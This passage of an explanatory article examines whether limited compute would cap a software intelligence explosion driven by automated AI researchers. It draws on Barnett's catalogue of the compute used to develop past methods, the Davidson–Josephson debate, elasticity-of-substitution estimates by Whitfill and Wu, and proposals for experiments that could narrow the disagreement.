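A larger workforce also can't always make discoveries in parallel, because some depend on earlier ones. Chinchilla scaling and FlashAttention both improved transformers, so a million extra researchers in 2016 would have had little reason to look for either until somebody had found the transformer. Ho and Whitfill mention an alternative equation by the economist Phil Trammell in which the current level of software limits how much extra researchers can add, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

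## How much computing power a discovery needs

Researchers need computing power to test a new idea, and often much more to confirm that it still works in large models. Developers then need a large training budget to get its full benefit. These amounts can differ greatly. The transformer's inventors tested it on a single machine with eight chips, but Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage over LSTMs grows with compute, so getting its full benefit takes an enormous budget.

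An AI company with a fixed stock of chips can already do large training runs, but the computing power needed to test and confirm ideas could limit its automated researchers. Suppose the company set aside $10^{26}$ FLOP for experiments and divided it equally among the 20 million automated researchers that Chan and colleagues estimate OpenAI could run. Each would get $5 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP.

### What past discoveries cost to develop

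*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining methods used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each method, Barnett estimated the training compute of every model in the original paper, including the ablations, and added them up. He also recorded the combined top speed of the chips the researchers used. The last column of the table converts his totals into time on eight H100s running at 40% of their top speed.

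| Method | Year | FLOP used in development | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (a way to cut text into tokens) | 2015 | $9.0 \times 10^{18}$ | 47 minutes |
| Transformer | 2017 | $4.0 \times 10^{19}$ | 3.5 hours |
| Rotary position embeddings | 2021 | $9.6 \times 10^{19}$ | 8 hours |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | $6.2 \times 10^{20}$ | 2 days |
| Chinchilla scaling | 2022 | $1.05 \times 10^{23}$ | 1 year |
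| DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts | 2024 | $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ | 14 months |
| Multi-token prediction (training a model to predict several tokens at once) | 2024 | $3.9 \times 10^{23}$ | nearly 4 years |

The transformer's experiments were remarkably cheap, but they still used eight times as much compute as each of the 20 million researchers would get.

Discovering Chinchilla scaling took about 2,600 times as much computing power as discovering the transformer, because the discovery was a pattern across hundreds of training runs. Barnett's figure must leave out the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, which alone took $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. DeepMind therefore used nearly six times as much computing power to confirm the rule at full scale as to find it.

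Nine of the 36 methods used a negligible number of operations. Most of these nine are ways of spreading a training run over many chips. Because they don't change the mathematical result, researchers can check them without training a whole model, though the check may briefly need a lot of hardware. Work on one such method used chips with the combined speed of about 1,500 A100s.

Among the other methods, the FLOP used in development grew 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and hardware speed grew 2.1-fold. Computing performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more on experiments.

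Barnett used the catalogue to estimate how many of these methods researchers could have developed if governments had capped their compute. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute would have allowed about half of them, and so would a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

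A cap of $10^{21}$ FLOP would have allowed 18 of the 36 methods, including 12 of the 15 from before 2022 but none of the eight from 2024. Even DeepSeek, which had limited access to the best chips, used more than $10^{23}$ FLOP on each of three methods from that year. If the trend continued to 2028, the median method that requires non-negligible compute would take about $10^{24}$ FLOP. Barnett accepts that a cap at that level might slow progress.

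Researchers may use more compute than they need because they have it. If their compute were capped, they could run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. But the catalogue leaves out failed experiments, work that companies keep secret and most later checks at larger scale. It therefore underestimates how much compute researchers used, though it may still overestimate how much they needed.

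### Can researchers rely on small experiments?

Josephson argues that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, which would make a software intelligence explosion harder. He attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain from algorithms to discoveries that depend on compute. His team's published estimates put that share at 86–89% on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply.

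His conclusion goes further than the paper he was summarising, which he co-wrote with Sanderson and colleagues. They call a discovery compute-dependent because of where its largest benefits appear, but add that researchers may often identify such a discovery in small experiments first. That fits Barnett's figure for the transformer, the largest gain on their list. They also conclude that language models would keep improving if computing power stopped growing tomorrow.

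Tom Davidson defended the value of small experiments a month before Josephson's post, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He considers the objection that progress depends on "near-frontier" experiments, which use, for example, 1% of a company's compute. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell significantly over the past ten years. If these experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. Researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of a company's compute.

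Josephson replies that the meaning of "small" has changed. An experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small next to GPT-4's training run but huge by the standards of a few years ago. He thinks experiments of this size are large enough to show which discoveries will work at scale, so companies don't constantly need frontier training runs.

Barnett's trend partly supports both of them. The compute behind a typical new method grew 2.5-fold a year, as Josephson's reply would suggest. But training compute for notable models grew about fourfold a year, so the experiments shrank by about 40% a year relative to large training runs, and researchers still found useful methods. The comparison is rough because it covers only published experiments, and the developers of notable models often kept theirs private.

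If the ratio between experiments and the largest training runs matters, freezing the stock of chips would help researchers, because the largest runs would stop growing and the ratio would stop falling. If the absolute size of experiments matters, researchers would lose the growth in experiment size that has contributed to progress until now. They would still have today's medium-sized experiments, which are far larger than the ones that produced the transformer.

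### What a freeze on compute would end

Scale dependence means that, without more chips, software progress would slow sharply in one respect. The transformer's advantage over an LSTM has grown every year because computing budgets grew, and on a fixed budget it would stop growing. The company could extend that growth a little by concentrating more of its chips on one run, but not for long.

A new scale-dependent discovery is a different matter, because the company already has a large budget to use it on. Suppose that an automated researcher finds an architecture whose advantage over the transformer doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, roughly as the transformer's own advantage did in the MIT extrapolation:

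| Training compute | Compute-equivalent gain of the new architecture |
|---|---|
| $10^{19}$ FLOP | 0.5 |
| $10^{20}$ FLOP | 1 |
| $10^{21}$ FLOP | 2 |
| $10^{22}$ FLOP | 4 |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 64 |

A company that can already train at $10^{26}$ FLOP would get the 64-fold gain in its next large run without buying more chips. Scale dependence therefore doesn't by itself rule out large gains on fixed hardware, or even a series of them.

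Recognising the discovery is the harder problem. A researcher who tested this architecture at $10^{19}$ FLOP would find it half as efficient as the transformer and would probably drop it. Two tests, at $10^{21}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP, would reveal the upward trend using about a ten-thousandth of the large run's compute. Small errors in measuring that trend would change the forecast considerably. If the gain appeared to grow 1.7-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, the forecast would be a 33-fold gain instead of a 64-fold one, and if it appeared to grow 2.3-fold, the forecast would be 112-fold, but any of these forecasts would justify a larger test.

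Such extrapolations have a mixed record. DeepMind's fixed-budget experiments used up to $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, and the resulting rule held for a model trained with about 200 times as much compute. But the rule it replaced was also extrapolated from small models, and developers followed it for two years.

The evidence on the transformer conflicts too. In the MIT tests, tiny transformers were several times as efficient as tiny LSTMs, so a small experiment would have been enough to notice the advantage. But Sanderson and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol in which LSTMs were more efficient at small scale. The MIT team may have used weaker LSTMs than it could have, which would have made the transformer's advantage look easier to notice than it was.

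Researchers can also be misled in the opposite direction. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Every one of these false leads costs a larger experiment. For example, a company could divide $10^{26}$ FLOP like this:

- test 10,000 ideas with $5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP each;
- test the best 100 again with $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP each;
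- confirm the best three with $10^{25}$ FLOP each.

Confirming just three ideas would take 30% of the budget, so better judgement about which ideas to drop would save a great deal of compute. Automated researchers with poor judgement could waste compute just as quickly.

A company could also look for many discoveries that help equally at every scale. Testing these takes little computing power, though Anson Ho suspects that large ones are hard to find.

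### How far labour can replace experiments

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, gives economists a more general way to ask whether a shortage of experiments would limit a huge research workforce. It measures how easily one input can replace another. If $\sigma$ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce compute with more thought, for instance by designing better experiments. If it is below 1, they can do so only up to a point.

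The usual formula is

$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

where $Y$ is research effort, $K$ is compute for experiments, $L$ is research labour and $\alpha$ is the weight on compute. All three quantities start at 1. If $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.5, $\rho$ is −1. Multiplying labour by 1,000 then gives

$$Y = \frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/1000} \approx 2.0$$

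A thousand times as many researchers would only double research effort, because the part that depends on experiments goes no faster. The table shows what happens with other values of $\sigma$ when compute stays fixed and $\alpha$ is 0.5:

| $\sigma$ | $\rho$ | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with 1 million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
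| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 0.5 | 270 | 250,000 | None |

Davidson reports that estimates of $\rho$ from other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit AI progress to between about 2 and 100 times today's pace. An earlier Epoch AI post cited an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing and argued that, at that value, an explosion would end before software had improved tenfold.

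A rough calculation gives a similar result. If each twofold improvement in software halves the growth rate, as the estimates used by Chan and colleagues roughly imply, progress would return to today's pace once software had improved 5.7-fold with a ceiling of 5.7, or 32-fold with a ceiling of 32.

Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher $\sigma$ in AI research than in a factory:

- **Better researchers.** Studies of other industries measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that raising every colleague from the median employee's level to the best employee's would speed up progress sixfold (the median answer).
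- **Cheaper experiments.** When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability.
- **Time to adapt.** Long-run estimates of $\sigma$ tend to be higher, because organisations eventually rearrange their work around whatever is plentiful. Fast-thinking AI systems might do this in days or weeks.
- **Other routes.** Progress might come from better data, or from better software around a model, if architecture experiments become too expensive.

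He also finds the low ceilings implausible. He thinks unlimited superintelligent researchers would make AI progress at least ten times as fast, and probably more than 30 times. Overall, he considers a $\rho$ between −0.2 and 0 most likely, which would leave the early part of an explosion largely intact. With 1,000 times the labour, research would be 10 to 32 times as fast across that range. With a million times the labour, it would be 24 to 1,000 times as fast, so the exact value of $\rho$ matters far more.

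The ceilings are sensitive to the rarely discussed assumption that compute and labour have equal weight. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of AI companies' research spending. If $\alpha$ is two-thirds instead of one-half, the ceiling at $\rho = -0.2$ drops from 32 to about 8, below the minimum that Davidson considers plausible. He could reply that $\rho$ must then be closer to zero, but this relies on his intuition about the ceiling, not on measurement.

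After allowing for compute bottlenecks, Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that software improves at least 100,000-fold in under a year without extra hardware. Ho disagrees with Davidson about how strong the bottleneck is, but gives equally extreme progress a chance of about 15%, which is within that range.

### One dataset, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate $\sigma$ from AI companies themselves. Over the past decade computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If companies can easily substitute compute for people, compute per employee should have risen more than in proportion to this change in relative prices. The paper therefore fits

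$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

where $K$ is research compute, $H$ is the number of employees, $w$ is the average wage and $p$ is the price of compute. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek up to 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

This gives a $\sigma$ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). When salaries doubled relative to the price of compute, companies increased compute per employee about sixfold. On this estimate, compute and labour are good substitutes. A large automated workforce could then keep accelerating progress even with a fixed supply of chips, as long as $r$ is above 1.

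Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford, which is research compute divided by training compute (times a constant for how far researchers can extrapolate). The estimate of $\sigma$ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. In the model $\sigma$ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, where extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. The result reverses because a single operation got cheaper relative to salaries while a near-frontier experiment got more expensive.

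If $\sigma$ is below 1, sustained acceleration on fixed compute requires discoveries to get easier as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, it requires $r$ to exceed 1 divided by labour's share of research, or 3 if that share is one-third. Davidson's point about experiments needing less compute doesn't apply to near-frontier experiments, because better algorithms also make the frontier model more capable and leave the ratio unchanged.

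Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The study has no direct data on research compute and assumes it was always one-third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in the data, although the paper is meant to measure how companies respond when it does. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate based on that number "could be badly wrong". The near-perfect fit ($R^2$ of 0.98) is not reassuring, because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

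The raw-compute estimate of $\sigma$ is less reliable than it looks. Calculating compute prices differently lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make compute and labour weak complements instead of strong substitutes. Using only data from 2020 onwards gives 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could again be below 1. Whitfill and Wu also point out that adding training compute to the equation changed $\sigma$, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

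The near-frontier estimate is much more robust to the same checks, staying between −0.77 and 0.13, but every version assumes that research compute tracks training compute. Davidson's historical argument also counts against the estimate, since algorithms kept improving while near-frontier experiments became scarcer.

Later research hasn't settled the question. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that experiments could be a strong complement to research labour but leaves them out of its model. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the compute used to run automated researchers from the compute used for experiments and for training. If the stock of chips is fixed, these uses compete, so a company that doubled its automated researchers by running more copies would have to take chips from other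 uses.

### Experiments that could narrow the disagreement

Ho and Whitfill argued in November 2025, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, that statistics on past spending had little more to offer. They proposed three kinds of experiment:

- **Random compute budgets.** Give otherwise similar researchers different amounts of compute, chosen at random, and compare how much they improve an algorithm. Unlike company accounts, this would separate the effect of compute from the tendency of successful teams to get more of it.
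- **Scaling tests.** Take methods that work in small training runs and measure how many of them still work in much larger ones.
- **Tests of data.** Hold the algorithm constant and change the training data, or the reverse, to find out which of them produced past gains.

Researchers have since done some of this at small scale. The September 2026 experiment tested the effect of data by combining each of seven training recipes with each of seven datasets, and the MIT ablations measured how several gains change with size. But the largest of these runs used about $10^{19}$ FLOP, far below the compute budgets for which companies need the answer. In early 2026 Ho was still asking for larger ablations and for evidence on what happens when researchers run short of compute.

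One reader of the proposal doubted that such experiments would reveal much beyond what ordinary machine-learning research had already covered. He suggested studying what stops AI from automating research tasks, such as its need for many examples. That would help predict when automation will arrive, but it wouldn't show how much compute the automated researchers would need afterwards.

Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to resolve the debate completely. Testing whether a method works at the frontier takes a frontier training run, which very few organisations can afford. A trial that randomly assigns compute budgets for only a few weeks could also make compute look like more of a bottleneck than it would be in the long run. Researchers who suddenly lose most of their compute may need time to find ways of working with less.
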